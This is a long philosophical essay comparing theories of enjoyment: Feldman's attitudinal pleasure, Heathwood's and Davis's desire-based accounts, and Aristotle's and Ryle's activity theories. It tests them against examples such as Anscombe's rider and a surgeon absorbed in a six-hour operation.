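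Feldman replaces the sensation with an attitude, which he calls attitudinal pleasure. People take attitudinal pleasure in states of affairs, just as they believe or hope that something is so, and they can do this without feeling anything. A sensation becomes a sensory pleasure when someone takes attitudinal pleasure in the fact that she is having it. Any sensation could qualify, including a burn that a masochist enjoys. Someone who prefers peace and quiet to thrills can also have a life full of pleasure if she is pleased about the peace and quiet.

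Feldman doubts that anyone can define this attitude, so he explains it with near-synonyms: a person takes attitudinal pleasure in something if she enjoys it, is pleased about it, is glad that it is happening or is delighted by it. He also contrasts it with sensory pleasure and with attitudinal pain, the attitude of someone who is pained by a fact. This explanation would fail the independence test if it were a definition, but Feldman isn't offering one, so we should ask only whether it picks out a single attitude.

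I doubt that is possible to grant without qualification, because the near-synonyms come apart.

Someone at a funeral may be glad, for its own sake, that a long eulogy for her friend is taking place, but not enjoy it. Feldman's list includes both "glad" and "enjoys", so it doesn't settle whether she takes attitudinal pleasure in the eulogy. His contrasts don't settle this either. A judge can approve of a sentence without taking pleasure in it, so attitudinal pleasure must be more than approval, but Feldman can't say that the difference is a feeling.

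Mason (2007) argues in *The Nature of Pleasure* that it is implausible that pleasure could have no feel. For example, an official might learn that her department has met its target and favour this for its own sake, yet feel nothing. Feldman must either count her as pleased or explain what is missing. Mason suggests that Feldman could keep the advantages of his theory by saying that the attitude itself has a feel.

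This would bring back a felt quality, but as part of the liking rather than the thing liked, which may be a better place for it. Liking a bath and liking a proof could feel alike even if the bath and the proof do not, so critics who compare sunbathing with beer may be comparing the wrong things. But Feldman gave up on a common feeling because he couldn't find one by introspection, and people who look for the feeling of liking may not find it either.

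The comparison with belief also causes problems. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, but she isn't enjoying her new job. Feldman therefore needs an attitude that is active at the time, and it isn't obvious what makes an attitude active if it involves no experience. Beliefs can also be about anyone's sensations at any time. A review of Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the question of why we can't enjoy other people's sensations a little, if enjoying a sensation is taking an attitude to the fact that it occurs. Someone can be glad that her friend is having a massage, but she can't enjoy the friend's massage. Pleasure can also spread from one thing to another. Good news may make the soup taste better, but believing the news doesn't produce a belief about the soup.

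### Enjoying riding and enjoying the thought of it

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1967 that enjoying an activity differs from taking pleasure in the fact that one is doing it. Suppose a woman gets back on a horse a year after a bad fall. She is stiff and rather bored, and she isn't enjoying the ride, but she is delighted that she is riding again. On Feldman's theory, to enjoy riding is to take pleasure in the fact that one is riding, so the theory wrongly implies that she is enjoying the ride.

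Feldman could reply that her delight has a different object, such as the fact that she is thinking about her riding. The review objects that this misdescribes her, because she is pleased about the riding and not about her own thoughts. This objection is especially awkward for Feldman because he introduces his attitude by relying on our ordinary sense of what we take pleasure in.

Katz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefers to say that people enjoy activities, and that riding and reflecting that one is riding are two different activities. He gives the example of Thomas Hobbes, who wrongly believed he had squared the circle. Hobbes might have enjoyed the geometry less as he became more pleased with himself for his supposed discovery. Katz's proposal easily accounts for this, but it makes the special attitude seem unnecessary, since enjoyment might just be a way of engaging in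 an activity.

The proposal also helps explain how babies and puppies enjoy things. A baby at the breast is enjoying herself, but it is doubtful that she can take an attitude to the proposition that she is suckling. Adults can form such propositions, but presumably don't during a nap or a warm bath. If the attitude could be directed at the sucking itself, the baby would need much less mental ability to enjoy it.

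Moods are harder to explain because they may not be directed at anything. Feldman could insist that every good mood has a hidden object, but the review replies that if we allow hidden objects, we may as well allow a hidden feeling, which he rejected because he couldn't find it. Katz instead suggests that pleasure is a welcoming stance that can be directed at a swim or a conversation but can also exist without any object. This covers moods, but "welcoming" needs explaining as much as "pleased" did, since people can welcome guests or test results without enjoying them.

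### Wanting what one believes one has

*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2006) gives a definition of being pleased that Feldman thought could not be given. On this definition, a person is pleased at a time that something is so if and only if, at that time, she desires it for its own sake and believes that it is so.

Heathwood requires belief rather than truth because people can be pleased about things that haven't happened. Al Gore was briefly delighted about winning an election he didn't win. Conversely, someone who wants a stranger to recover isn't pleased by the recovery if he never hears about it. The desire and the belief must also occur at the same time. Suppose a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party for most of his life, but comes to prefer easy listening a week beforehand. If the band plays rock and roll, he gets what he wanted for decades, but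 he isn't pleased.

Heathwood wanted to floss and knew he was flossing, but he reports that he took no pleasure in it at any point. His definition correctly excludes this case because it requires wanting something "for its own sake", and he wanted to floss only for the sake of his teeth. His shorter formula for sensations counts a sensation as a pleasure if the person having it wants to be having it.

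He can use that formula to answer Anscombe. The woman on the horse wants to be riding and believes that she is, so she is pleased that she is riding. But she doesn't want the jolting and the stiffness, so she isn't enjoying the sensations of the ride. This answer works well for riding but less well for chess. Someone can be delighted to be playing chess again and still be bored by the game, and her boredom is harder to explain this way because chess involves hardly any sensations for her to want or not want.

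Heathwood also argues that desire is more basic than pleasure. Nobody can be pleased that something is so without believing it, and he thinks one attitude can't require another if the two are distinct. This connection makes sense if being pleased includes believing, just as being a bachelor includes being male. But this argument shows at most that belief is one part of being pleased. The other part could be desire, or a kind of liking that we can't reduce to desire.

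### Davis's sum

Davis proposed a similar theory in 1981 but allowed belief to come in degrees. To find how happy someone is at a given moment, he multiplies how strongly she believes each proposition she is thinking by how strongly she desires it, then adds up the products.

Suppose Ana is on a train to the coast. Belief runs from 0 to 1, and desire is negative for things she wants not to be the case. She is thinking three things.

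| Ana's thought | Desire | Belief | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am on my way to the sea | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| My friend will be at the station | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| I left the kitchen window open | −6 | 0.5 | −3 |

Her total is 6. If her friend sends a message from the platform, her belief that he will be there rises to 1 and the total rises to 10. If she then forgets about the window, the total rises to 13, even though the window may still be open.

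This seems about right, but suppose her friend writes to say he isn't coming. Her belief that he will be at the station falls to 0, so that line contributes nothing and her total falls only to 2. Ana would be slightly happy, when she should be disappointed. To get the right answer, we have to add her thought that he isn't coming, which has a desire of −8 and a belief of 1. That brings the total to −6.

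Ana may already have been thinking, before his message, that he might not come. At a belief of 0.5, that thought would have contributed −4 and cancelled the contribution from her hope of seeing him. Her total therefore depends on whether she thinks about his coming, his not coming, or both. Davis might welcome this, since optimists do seem to get more enjoyment from uncertainty than worriers. But he would also need a rule to stop "he will be at the station" and "he will meet my train" from counting as two separate joys.

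The calculation also assumes that a desire of 8 is twice as strong as a desire of 4. If we measure strength by how hard someone would try to get a thing, Sidgwick's point about excitement applies again. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, holds that desires don't always motivate people in proportion to their strength. That would protect the theory from the gambler example, but we would then need another way to measure a desire's strength. We can't use how much the person would enjoy getting what she wants, because the sum is supposed to measure enjoyment in the first place.

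### What a desire theory means for hedonists

Desire-based definitions do very well on the value test because nobody can be indifferent to something she wants for its own sake and believes she has. Felt-quality theories, by contrast, allow that someone could feel pleasure and be indifferent to it.

Hedonism, as Heathwood states it, adds up how pleased a person is over her life. The desire theory he favours adds up how strongly she desires the things she believes she is getting. If being pleased is just desiring something and believing one has it, these are the same theory, which hedonists may not like. In his later book, Heathwood concludes that the desire theory is the more fundamental description, and that anyone who wants to remain a hedonist should accept Feldman's undefined attitude instead.

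Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, denies that an attitude theory of pleasure makes hedonism subjective. On his classification, a subjective theory counts things as good only if they are objects of the person's attitudes, whereas the hedonist values the experience of having the attitude. Heathwood's broader classification lets a subjective theory also count states that involve a favourable attitude as good, so the two philosophers disagree mostly about the word "subjective".

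### Surprises

Plato noticed that people enjoy sights, sounds and scents that they had no prior desire for. For example, someone walking past a garden might smell jasmine and be delighted, although she hadn't wanted to smell anything.

Heathwood answers a similar objection with a story about his wife, who began massaging his shoulders while he was writing. He hadn't been wanting a massage, but as soon as he became aware of the sensations, he wanted to be feeling them. If she had asked whether to keep going, he would have said yes. His definition requires only that desire and belief occur together, so it doesn't matter that the desire was new, and the same reply works for the jasmine example.

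He deals in the same way with people who get what they want but don't enjoy it. He once wanted Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, and hated them at the first mouthful. He says he stopped wanting the taste once he had it. His evidence is that he didn't take a second bite and wanted to spit out the first.

Others have tried to find a desire that the passer-by had before she smelled the jasmine. Joseph Butler, in the eighteenth century, seems to have counted unconscious needs as something like desires. Mariqueo-Russell thinks that people have standing desires for certain affective states, in which case the scent could give her something she had wanted all along. That may be a good defence of a desire theory of well-being, but it can't help to define enjoyment unless we can say which affective states people have standing desires for without describing them as the pleasant ones.

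In the 1980s, Warner developed an account that defines enjoyment partly by a desire that the activity itself causes. Roughly, someone enjoys an activity if doing it causes her to believe that it has certain features and to want, for its own sake, to be doing something with those features. For example, Ana enjoys a climb if climbing makes her believe that the climb is high and difficult and makes her want, for its own sake, to be doing something high and difficult.

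Warner's causal condition is an improvement. Suppose a man has looked forward to a party for weeks. At eleven o'clock he still wants to be there and knows that he is there, but he is having a dull time. Heathwood's definition seems to count him as pleased to be at the party, which might suggest that he is enjoying it. On Warner's account he isn't, because his desire comes from his earlier plans, not from the party.

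### Cravings

Parfit's addict strongly wants his morning dose and believes that he is getting it, but gets no pleasure from it. Katz adds that someone with an ordinary itch can likewise intensely want to go on scratching, and do so, without enjoying it.

Heathwood's treatment of flossing suggests the reply that the addict may want the drug only to avoid suffering, and not for its own sake. That is plausible for Parfit's drug, but some cravings have no further purpose. Suppose a woman picks at the skin of her thumb while she watches a film, but not to relieve any discomfort. She wants to be picking at it and knows that she is doing so, but she doesn't enjoy it. Warner's causal condition doesn't exclude this case either, since picking at each bit of loose skin makes her want to pick at the next.

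The question Heathwood imagined his wife asking does not help here. The man scrolling on his phone at two in the morning might well say yes if someone asked whether he wanted to carry on.

Heathwood could reply that such people also have other desires. He holds that being bored is wanting to do something else, and he doubts that anyone could be bored while getting everything he wanted at every moment. The man with the phone presumably wants to be asleep, so perhaps he does get a little enjoyment from scrolling, but his frustration outweighs it. But this implies that he would enjoy himself more if he merely stopped wanting to sleep, with no other change in what the scrolling was like for him, whereas it would be more natural to say that he had stopped minding.

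In the opposite case, a person has the right attitude to something but takes no pleasure in it. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions the medieval philosopher William of Ockham's example of a deeply depressed person, who may be in this state. A father might want, for its own sake, to be with his children, know that he is with them, and be unable to enjoy it. Heathwood could reply that the father has lost the desire and only believes he ought to have it. Some depressed people do describe themselves that way, but others say that they want to be with their children as much as ever, and that this is why the absence of pleasure is so dreadful.

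### How the repair leads back to enjoyment

Heathwood has since distinguished two senses of wanting. A person wants something in the merely behavioural sense if she is disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get it, and in the more robust sense if she is genuinely attracted to it. He introduced the distinction to say which desires matter for well-being, but it also seems to be what a desire-based definition of enjoyment needs. The woman watching the film wants to pick at her thumb only in the behavioural sense, so she isn't enjoying the picking.

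The definition now says that to enjoy something is to be genuinely attracted to it, for its own sake, while believing that one has it. Genuine attraction can't just be a strong pull or a desire with no further purpose, because the woman feels a strong pull to pick at her thumb and has no further purpose in doing so. The obvious explanation is that an activity genuinely attracts someone if it appeals to her, or if she is keen on it and likes the idea of doing it. But we would normally decide whether picking at her thumb appeals to her, while she is doing it, by asking whether she likes it. If that is the only way to decide, the definition is circular, because we have to know whether she enjoys the activity before we can tell whether it genuinely attracts her.

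The 2006 article has the same circularity. Heathwood argues that someone who enjoys a thing must like it, that liking it means being "into it", that being into it means being for it, and that being for it is just desiring it. Each step is plausible, but a definition must also work in the other direction, from desire to enjoyment, and there the steps fail. A voter, for example, can be for a tax without being into it. To get back to enjoyment, we would have to pick out the ways of being for something that amount to liking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that limiting the desires to avoid every such counterexample seems to require building pleasure, or something like it, into them.

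Heathwood's best reply is that attraction can occur without enjoyment. A child can be attracted to a holiday that is still a month away. So "attracted" is not a synonym for "enjoying", and someone could perhaps learn to recognise attraction in children waiting for holidays and then apply the concept to people who already have what they want.

This does not always work, because attraction often looks the same as craving beforehand. A smoker on a long flight may think about cigarettes constantly, picture the first one in detail and get excited as the plane lands, yet smoke it without pleasure. Outwardly, he seemed as attracted as the child. Experiments that separate wanting from liking also suggest that the pull towards a reward can survive when the liking is weak or absent. Heathwood could say that the smoker was never genuinely attracted, or that the attraction ended when he lit the cigarette.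 But with the Froot Loops there was separate evidence that the desire had gone, whereas the smoker finishes his cigarette and lights another. The only reason to deny that he is attracted to smoking is that he isn't enjoying it.

Another way to identify genuine attraction would be through the pleasure of anticipation. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, observes that when a person desires something, the idea of it typically pleases her. Someone might then define genuine attraction as desire for something whose idea is pleasing. But on a desire-based theory, this definition leads to an infinite regress. For an idea to please someone, she must be genuinely attracted to having it, which requires that the idea of having that idea also please her, and so on.

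Heathwood could instead leave attraction undefined and teach it by examples. This is a legitimate approach, and the theory would still be informative, since it would connect enjoying a holiday with looking forward to one. But he would lose his advantage over Feldman, who left attitudinal pleasure undefined, and over Locke, who thought pleasure can't be defined and we know it only by experience. He would also have to rely on the examples in cases where competent speakers disagree.

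### Whether liking or pleasantness comes first

A definition of enjoyment could classify every case correctly and still reverse the order of explanation. If we like experiences because they are pleasant, their pleasantness can't consist in our liking them. For this reason, Smuts (2011) calls the motivational theory of pleasure "backwards" in *The feels good theory of pleasure*. He thinks all pleasures feel good, and that philosophers adopted such a counterintuitive theory mainly because they couldn't find a feeling that all pleasures share.

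Heathwood's account of his massage seems to support Smuts. He writes that he wanted to feel the sensations as soon as he became aware of how wonderful they were, which suggests that he wanted them because they were already wonderful. His account of the cereal points the other way. He hated it because it was far too sweet, and sweetness is the sort of ordinary quality for which Broad thought we like or dislike things. Someone who is asked why she likes a peach will probably say that it is cold and juicy, since saying that it is pleasant would add little.

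Attitude theorists can also explain why it often sounds right to say that we want things because they are pleasant. Suppose a man books a massage for tomorrow because it will be pleasant. An attitude theorist can take this to mean that he expects to like it when he gets it. His desire today then depends on how pleasant the massage will be, which depends on whether he likes it tomorrow. This is not circular, because the two attitudes occur on different days.

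The reply is less convincing if the later attitude is also a desire. During the massage, he may want it to continue because he is liking it. This seems to explain his desire, but it would not if liking the massage were just wanting to be having it. Broad's version of the attitude theory can plausibly put liking first and desire second, whereas Heathwood's has trouble distinguishing them. The drawback of Broad's version is that it leaves liking unexplained.

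*Pleasure and Desire*, a more recent rival that draws on work from 2024, treats pleasure as a representation of adaptive value, roughly a signal that something is good for the organism. On this view, too, pleasure isn't a kind of desire. It has a subtle feel when it is conscious, but it can also be unconscious, as when the gut sends the brain reward signals about sugar and fat. This may be a good theory of something that guides animals' choices, but it is too broad as a definition of enjoyment, because a person who is unaware of those signals isn't yet enjoying anything. It also makes the value test harder to pass. If a couple using contraception enjoy sex, their enjoyment may represent an adaptive benefit that they are taking care to avoid, yet the evening seems no less good for them.

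## Defining enjoyment by absorbed activity, with or without felt pleasure

Suppose a surgeon spends six hours absorbed in repairing a heart valve. When a colleague asks her afterwards what it was like, she remembers the stitching, some bleeding in the third hour and having to ask for more light, but she can't recall a single pleasant feeling. Still, she says without hesitation that she enjoyed it. On an activity theory of enjoyment, to enjoy something is to do it in a certain way, such as unimpeded and with full attention, so she could have enjoyed operating without any additional feeling.

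Her answers aren't especially odd. Tang (2020), in *Is Pleasure Sensation?*, imagines a tennis player who can list plenty of pleasant sensations, such as the thrill of serving an ace and the feel of hitting the ball cleanly. When asked which of these is the pleasure of playing tennis, he is baffled and says impatiently that he was enjoying the whole game. That includes his double faults. He didn't like serving them, but the game would have been duller if nothing could go wrong.

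William Alston (1967), in an encyclopaedia entry on pleasure, gives two further reasons for denying that such enjoyment is a sensation. First, strong sensations tend to take over a person's attention. If a pianist's enjoyment were a sensation, she would find it harder to concentrate on her playing the more she enjoyed it, but in fact she finds it easier. Second, a tennis player may be aware of the humid air and a plane overhead while playing. If enjoyment were a sensation that merely occurred at the same time as the game, nothing would make it enjoyment of the tennis rather than of the plane. Neither argument refutes Duncker's version of the felt-quality theory, since a pleasant tone could belong to the player's experience of the tennis alone, but activity theorists don't need such a tone to define enjoyment.

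### Aristotle's two formulas

Aristotle developed his theory in opposition to Plato's view that pleasure is the perception of a restoration, as when a thirsty man drinks. Aristotle objected that we enjoy sights, sounds and thinking without being restored to anything. Wolfsdorf explains in *Aristotle on Pleasure and Ἐνέργεια* that even when the thirsty man drinks, his body fills up but is not what is pleased. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle therefore calls pleasure the activity of a natural disposition and replaces Plato's "perceived" with "unimpeded".

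The Greek word translated here as "activity" is *energeia*. Wolfsdorf, in *Ancient and Contemporary Philosophical Conceptions of Pleasure*, prefers "activation" and compares it to waking a computer from sleep mode. Someone with her eyes shut has the power of sight, and she activates it when she opens them and looks. The activation is unimpeded if her eyes are healthy, there is something to look at and there is enough light. Similarly, the surgeon's activity is unimpeded if she is well trained and alert, her team is competent, and the valve requires skills she has.

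In Book 10, Aristotle gives a different formula, on which pleasure completes an activity as an additional end, like the bloom on people in their prime. He says it does this roughly as health makes a patient healthy, by being the condition she is in, rather than as a doctor does, by treating her.

Commentators disagree about how much this explains. Anscombe said the difficulty of the subject had reduced Aristotle to "sheer babble". Strohl, in *Aristotle on the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, finds the view clear and takes it to be that pleasure just is the perfection an activity has when a capacity in good condition meets a fine object. Wolfsdorf thinks Aristotle tells us what sort of thing pleasure is but never what it is. Price (2017) suggests reading Book 7 as an account of pleasures in the plural and Book 10 as an attempt to place pleasure in the singular. On that reading, the two formulas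 needn't conflict.

By the Book 7 formula, the surgeon enjoyed operating simply because she operated without impediment. By the Book 10 formula, her enjoyment required something more, and unless Strohl is right, we don't know what. Wolfsdorf raises the possibility that it is a favourable attitude. Aristotle says that someone who abstains from bodily pleasures and enjoys abstaining is moderate, while someone who abstains and resents it is self-indulgent. Both abstain, so the difference seems to lie in their attitude to abstaining. If such an attitude is what completes an activity, Aristotle ended up with an attitude theory, and he would have to explain what the attitude is.

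On Strohl's reading, though, Aristotle has a good answer to the heterogeneity objection. A perfect bed is supportive and soft, and a perfect blender is fast and quiet. It isn't arbitrary to call both perfect, because each does well what it is for, even though they share no ingredient that makes them perfect. Enjoying a bath and enjoying a proof could be related in the same way.

Aristotle also gives some evidence that pleasure belongs to the activity. People who enjoy geometry become better at it, whereas pleasure from another source distracts them. This difference would be strange if every activity produced the same kind of pleasant feeling.

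### The foul smell

John Stuart Mill attacked this theory in *Sir William Hamilton's Theory of Pleasure and Pain*, a chapter of his book on Hamilton, a Scottish philosopher whom he took to be speaking for Aristotle. Katz expands the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If pleasure is the perfection of an activity, then the more precise and informative of two perceptions should be the more pleasant, other things being equal. But when both perceptions are of bad smells, the more precise and informative one may be the more unpleasant.

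Suppose a cook with an excellent nose opens a refrigerator containing rotten fish. Her sense of smell is healthy and unimpeded, and she can distinguish every note of the rot. A colleague with a heavy cold smells almost nothing. The Book 7 formula implies that the cook, not her colleague, is having pleasure.

Aristotle says that a perfect activity needs a fine object as well as a sound capacity, so the natural reply is that rotten fish isn't a suitable object for the sense of smell. But this only helps if we can tell which objects are suitable without asking which ones people enjoy. If a suitable smell is one that people like smelling, we are moving "in a small circle", as Katz puts it, because the definition amounts to the claim that we enjoy smelling the things we enjoy smelling.

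Strohl's Aristotle can pick out fine objects without mentioning enjoyment. A fine object must let a capacity fulfil its nature. Using the capacity completely isn't enough, since Strohl concedes that a thoroughly ugly thing might do that. But one job of smell is presumably to warn us off bad food, and the cook's sense of smell does this superbly. To exclude the fish, an Aristotelian would have to say that the real purpose of smell is to appreciate fine smells, and it is hard to see why anyone would believe that without already having enjoyment in mind.

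The problem is worse for ordinary low pleasures. Strohl sometimes craves a cheap diner breakfast and would enjoy it more than a good one from a bistro. He points out that Aristotle allows for this, because people in a deficient condition can enjoy inferior things that match it. A symphony's fit with a listener can at least be judged by something besides liking, such as how much trained listening the music requires. But the only sign that the greasy eggs match the eater's condition seems to be that he enjoys them.

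Music also poses a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pleasure*, members of an orchestra are often bored while giving a nearly flawless performance of a familiar piece. They are bored even though they are highly skilled, the piece may be a masterpiece, and nothing gets in their way.

Enjoyment also does not require anything to be working at its best, since people can enjoy being half asleep on a Sunday morning. An Aristotelian could claim only that pleasure is *some* way of performing activities and leave scientists to find out which. Katz thinks this position is possible but that nobody has yet shown that such a way exists.

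### Ryle's blotting paper

In the middle of the twentieth century, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle revived the idea that enjoyment is a way of doing something, but left out the natural purposes. He thought that to enjoy an activity is to do it wholeheartedly, too absorbed to be distracted by other activities or by feelings. His example was a child playing with a clockwork train. The game absorbs the child completely, as blotting paper absorbs ink, whereas the father, who was persuaded to join in, has to make himself play.

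On this account the surgeon is a model case of enjoyment, because she was so absorbed that she had no attention left for a pleasant feeling. Ryle also thought that attention is a disposition to behave in certain ways rather than an inner event, so enjoyment shows in the activity itself. Tang illustrates this with a tennis player who hurries back into position after every shot, while a bored player stands and watches where the ball goes. But a professional who has come to hate tennis may hurry back just as promptly. Wolfsdorf notes that Ryle could explain this special kind of absorption only through similes, such as the blotting paper and a town occupied by friendly troops.

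Ryle's main argument that pleasure is a kind of attention was that nobody can enjoy music she is too preoccupied to hear. Goldstein (1979), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion*, agrees that enjoying music requires attention but denies that this makes pleasure a kind of attention. Riding a bicycle slowly requires attention, because riding a bicycle does, but slowness isn't a form of attention. Similarly, a noise ordinarily gives someone a headache only if she hears it, but the headache isn't a form of attention. Attention may be necessary for music to please us without being part of the pleasure.

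Many pleasures involve little attention. People enjoy sunbathing, massages and background music, and Goldstein sees no contradiction in saying that a careless, inattentive driver loves driving. If "absorbed" were stretched to cover the sunbather, it would mean little more than "not oblivious".

Absorption also does badly on the degree test. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that the more something pleases a person, the more it absorbs her attention. Goldstein replies that chess players often concentrate as hard on games they lose as on games they win, but tend to enjoy losing less. A massage can give great pleasure to someone who is barely thinking about it.

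Tang would limit Ryle's account to activities that take intelligence, like tennis and writing novels. He thinks the pleasure of steak or a massage is often just the sensation. This is sensible, but it means a satisfaction theorist has to compare an amount of absorption with an amount of sensation to decide whether the surgeon would have been better off in a spa.

### Absorption in dread and compulsion

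People can be absorbed in what they don't enjoy, even in activities that take intelligence. Ryle admitted that alarming and disgusting things capture our attention too. Alasdair MacIntyre's example was the increasing pressure of a thumbscrew. Goldstein describes someone canoeing through very dangerous water who concentrates completely, doesn't want distractions, and is terrified.

The obvious way to repair the account is to specify which kind of absorption counts as enjoyment. Terence Penelhum thought that enjoyment was effortless, in that it draws our attention without our having to direct it. But a thumbscrew also draws its victim's attention without effort. W. B. Gallie, the first philosopher to comment on Ryle's account, thought that enjoyment was an appraising sort of attention, which he called "appreciative". This does exclude the thumbscrew, but only because saying that someone appreciates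 Mahler already implies that she enjoys him, as Goldstein points out. Goldstein makes the same objection to defining enjoyment as doing something with zest.

A more promising repair is to count absorption as enjoyment only when the person isn't suffering. This isn't circular, because we can explain fear and pain without mentioning enjoyment. It solves the cases of the canoeist and the thumbscrew, but not compulsion.

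Suppose Ravi plays a puzzle game on his phone at a railway station for two hours. He plays fast and well, never has to urge himself on, and doesn't notice three of his trains leave. He isn't afraid or in pain. When the battery dies, he says that he hadn't been enjoying it and can't think why he carried on. Ravi and the surgeon paid the same kind of attention to what they were doing. We think she enjoyed herself and he didn't, mainly because that is what they tell us.

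Ryle also equated enjoying an activity with wanting to do it and not wanting to do anything else. Ravi wanted to go home, so he didn't enjoy the game if a background wish rules out enjoyment. But then the surgeon didn't enjoy the operation either, if she wanted to be at her daughter's birthday party. If only a distraction felt at the time rules out enjoyment, Ravi could have enjoyed the game, because he never thought about his train.

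### What flow research adds

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied absorption, which he called "flow". In flow, people lose their sense of self in a task that matches their skill, takes all their concentration and gives them immediate feedback. To compare flow with the rest of life, he used the experience-sampling method, which prompts people at random moments of the day to report what they are doing and how they feel.

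As Katz reads the evidence, flow correlates best with reports of concentration, fairly well with reports of enjoyment, and not that well with ratings of happiness. If flow, enjoyment and happiness were the same thing, their ratings should rise and fall together. Katz gives only this ranking, without figures, so we can't tell how large the differences are. The correlation with concentration is also unsurprising, because full concentration is one of the conditions for calling something flow.

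Flow matches happiness only weakly. In 1997 Csikszentmihalyi acknowledged that people rate themselves happier when they are eating and socialising than during the activities he recommends. His explanation is that people notice happiness afterwards. Someone in flow has no attention to spare for how she is doing, so she can look back and feel happy about the task only when it is over.

That fits the surgeon whether she was happy for six hours and first noticed it in the changing room, or only became happy there. More sampling may not show which is true, since asking someone to stop and rate her happiness also interrupts the state she is supposed to be rating.

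Csikszentmihalyi distinguishes the enjoyment of flow from pleasure, which he regards as passive. Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, similarly distinguishes pleasures, which have a strong felt component, from gratifications, which are activities that engage us fully and often leave no room for feeling. The surgeon's operation was a gratification. The distinction is useful for sorting activities, and seeking out more gratifications may well be good advice, but we can't tell whether the operation was good for her just by calling it a gratification. Ravi's game also engaged him fully and left no room for feeling. If we refuse to call it a gratification because it didn't gratify him, our definition is circular again.

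Katz has other doubts about the link between flow and enjoyment. Csikszentmihalyi connects flow with perfecting one's skills, but practising is often hard work, and using a skill one already has tends to be more fun. Csikszentmihalyi may still be right to recommend practice, because it can make later years more enjoyable. Katz also tentatively suggests that flow and happiness may differ because engagement involves dopamine while bliss involves opioids. If so, activity theories of enjoyment face a problem, because Berridge's rats apparently went on liking sugar without most of their dopamine. If flow depends mostly on dopamine, it may be closer to wanting than to liking, which could explain how a game can absorb someone who doesn't enjoy it.

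### What the six hours were worth

A satisfaction theorist has to say how, if at all, the operation affected the surgeon's well-being. There are at least six possible answers, and each has drawbacks.

**The surgeon felt pleasure but didn't notice it.** This is possible because introspection is unreliable enough to miss a pleasure, and the surgeon had less opportunity to introspect than most people. Katz thinks pleasure generally fixes our attention on what pleases us rather than on the pleasure itself, which would explain why the pianist's enjoyment helps her concentrate. Some psychologists recognise two basic positive emotions, joy and interest, so the surgeon may have searched her memory for joy and overlooked the interest she felt throughout.

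On this answer, the surgeon is wrong that she felt no pleasure, yet her report that she enjoyed the operation is weak evidence that she felt any. If she never noticed a pleasant feeling, she can't be remembering one when she makes that report. She might equally have had six hours of strain that she didn't notice. She could at least have been aware of interest, but people can be very interested in something they don't enjoy, such as a car crash.

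**The surgeon had the attitude without any feeling.** Feldman's attitudinal pleasure doesn't require a feeling, so she could have taken pleasure in operating throughout. Alston thought the most promising account of this type was one he found in Sidgwick, among others. On that account, getting pleasure from an experience means that, at the time, one would rather have it than not, because of how it feels and regardless of its consequences. "How it feels" can refer to any felt quality, such as calm or excitement, and not just a special feeling of pleasure. This answer explains how the surgeon knows that she enjoyed herself. People know their own preferences and intentions directly, without first detecting a feeling, just as she knows that she intends to go home.

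But in the fourth hour the surgeon was thinking about the valve, not about what she would rather be doing. She preferred to be operating only in the sense that she would have said so if asked. Suppose a second surgeon's six hours were exactly the same from the inside, except that she would have said no. On this account the first surgeon had a good afternoon and the second didn't, which a hedonist who thinks that only experience can benefit people has to reject. Alston's definition also excludes preferences based on consequences. If the first surgeon would have had no interest in performing the same operation on a perfect simulator, it seems that she wanted to do it for the patient's sake, and then it doesn't count as a pleasure by his definition.

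If the value lies in the surgeon's satisfaction afterwards, it need not come from enjoying the operation, because being pleased that something happened isn't the same as having enjoyed it. Another surgeon who loathed every minute might be just as pleased that evening because the patient survived. According to Wolfsdorf, Penelhum separated being pleased from enjoyment partly by their timing. A chess player can be pleased for hours after a winning move, whereas the enjoyment of eating an ice cream stops when the ice cream is finished. Justin Gosling, writing in 1969, allowed that some enjoyments please people at the time while others cause or dispose them to be pleased later. His view makes sense of the first surgeon's answers, since she says she enjoyed the operation once it is over and she is pleased.

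This answer also makes the value of the six hours depend on what happens next. If she faints on her way out of the theatre and wakes with no memory of the day, the operation contributed nothing to her well-being. If she is pleased for twenty minutes before she falls asleep, six hours of work she loved seem to have been worth twenty minutes of satisfaction.

**Absorption is itself enjoyment.** This view fits what the surgeon says about the six hours and counts all of them as enjoyment. But it also implies that Ravi enjoyed his game, which he denies. If he is wrong, it is unclear why the surgeon's word should count for more than his. One could add a condition that excludes him, but the conditions philosophers have tried so far either fail to do so or assume that we already know who is enjoying himself. Even with the right condition, defenders of the view would still have to explain why complete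 attention is good for the person who gives it, as well as useful to the patient.

A strict hedonist who trusts the surgeon's report of her feelings can say that the operation added nothing to her well-being in itself, and so was worth no more to her in that respect than six hours of dreamless sleep. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the operation also did the patient a great deal of good, earned the surgeon her salary, and gave her a pleasant evening. The hedonist can suggest that we are counting these effects when we think the operation must also have been good for her in itself.

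We can check this by setting aside the operation's effects. Suppose she sleeps for six hours while someone else saves the patient, then wakes up with a false memory of operating, the same salary and the same pleasant evening. A strict hedonist would say she has lost nothing, but many people would disagree. The problem is greater for people who love their work, because they may spend much of their waking lives absorbed in it. On the hedonist's view, a surgeon who spent thirty years of afternoons this way would have been better off as a less talented person who felt more simple pleasures.

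**Well-being includes something besides satisfaction.** Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, argues that a life with no pleasure or pain could still be good to some extent for the person living it, if it was particularly successful. He also thinks a very pleasant life could be good for someone who never succeeded at anything worthwhile. He concludes that well-being has more than one component and builds a theory out of happiness and success. On that kind of theory, the surgeon's afternoon could be good for her even if she felt nothing.

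A satisfaction theorist who accepts Sarch's two-component theory gives up her own, at least as an account of the whole of well-being. She might first question the example, since it is hard to imagine a successful life without also imagining that the person is pleased with it. Sarch's theory may also locate the value in the wrong place. If a blood clot kills the patient that night, the operation has failed, but the surgeon's six hours at the table were the same as if he had lived. And because happiness is still one of the two components, Sarch would still need to know whether the surgeon enjoyed the afternoon to work out how well it went for her.

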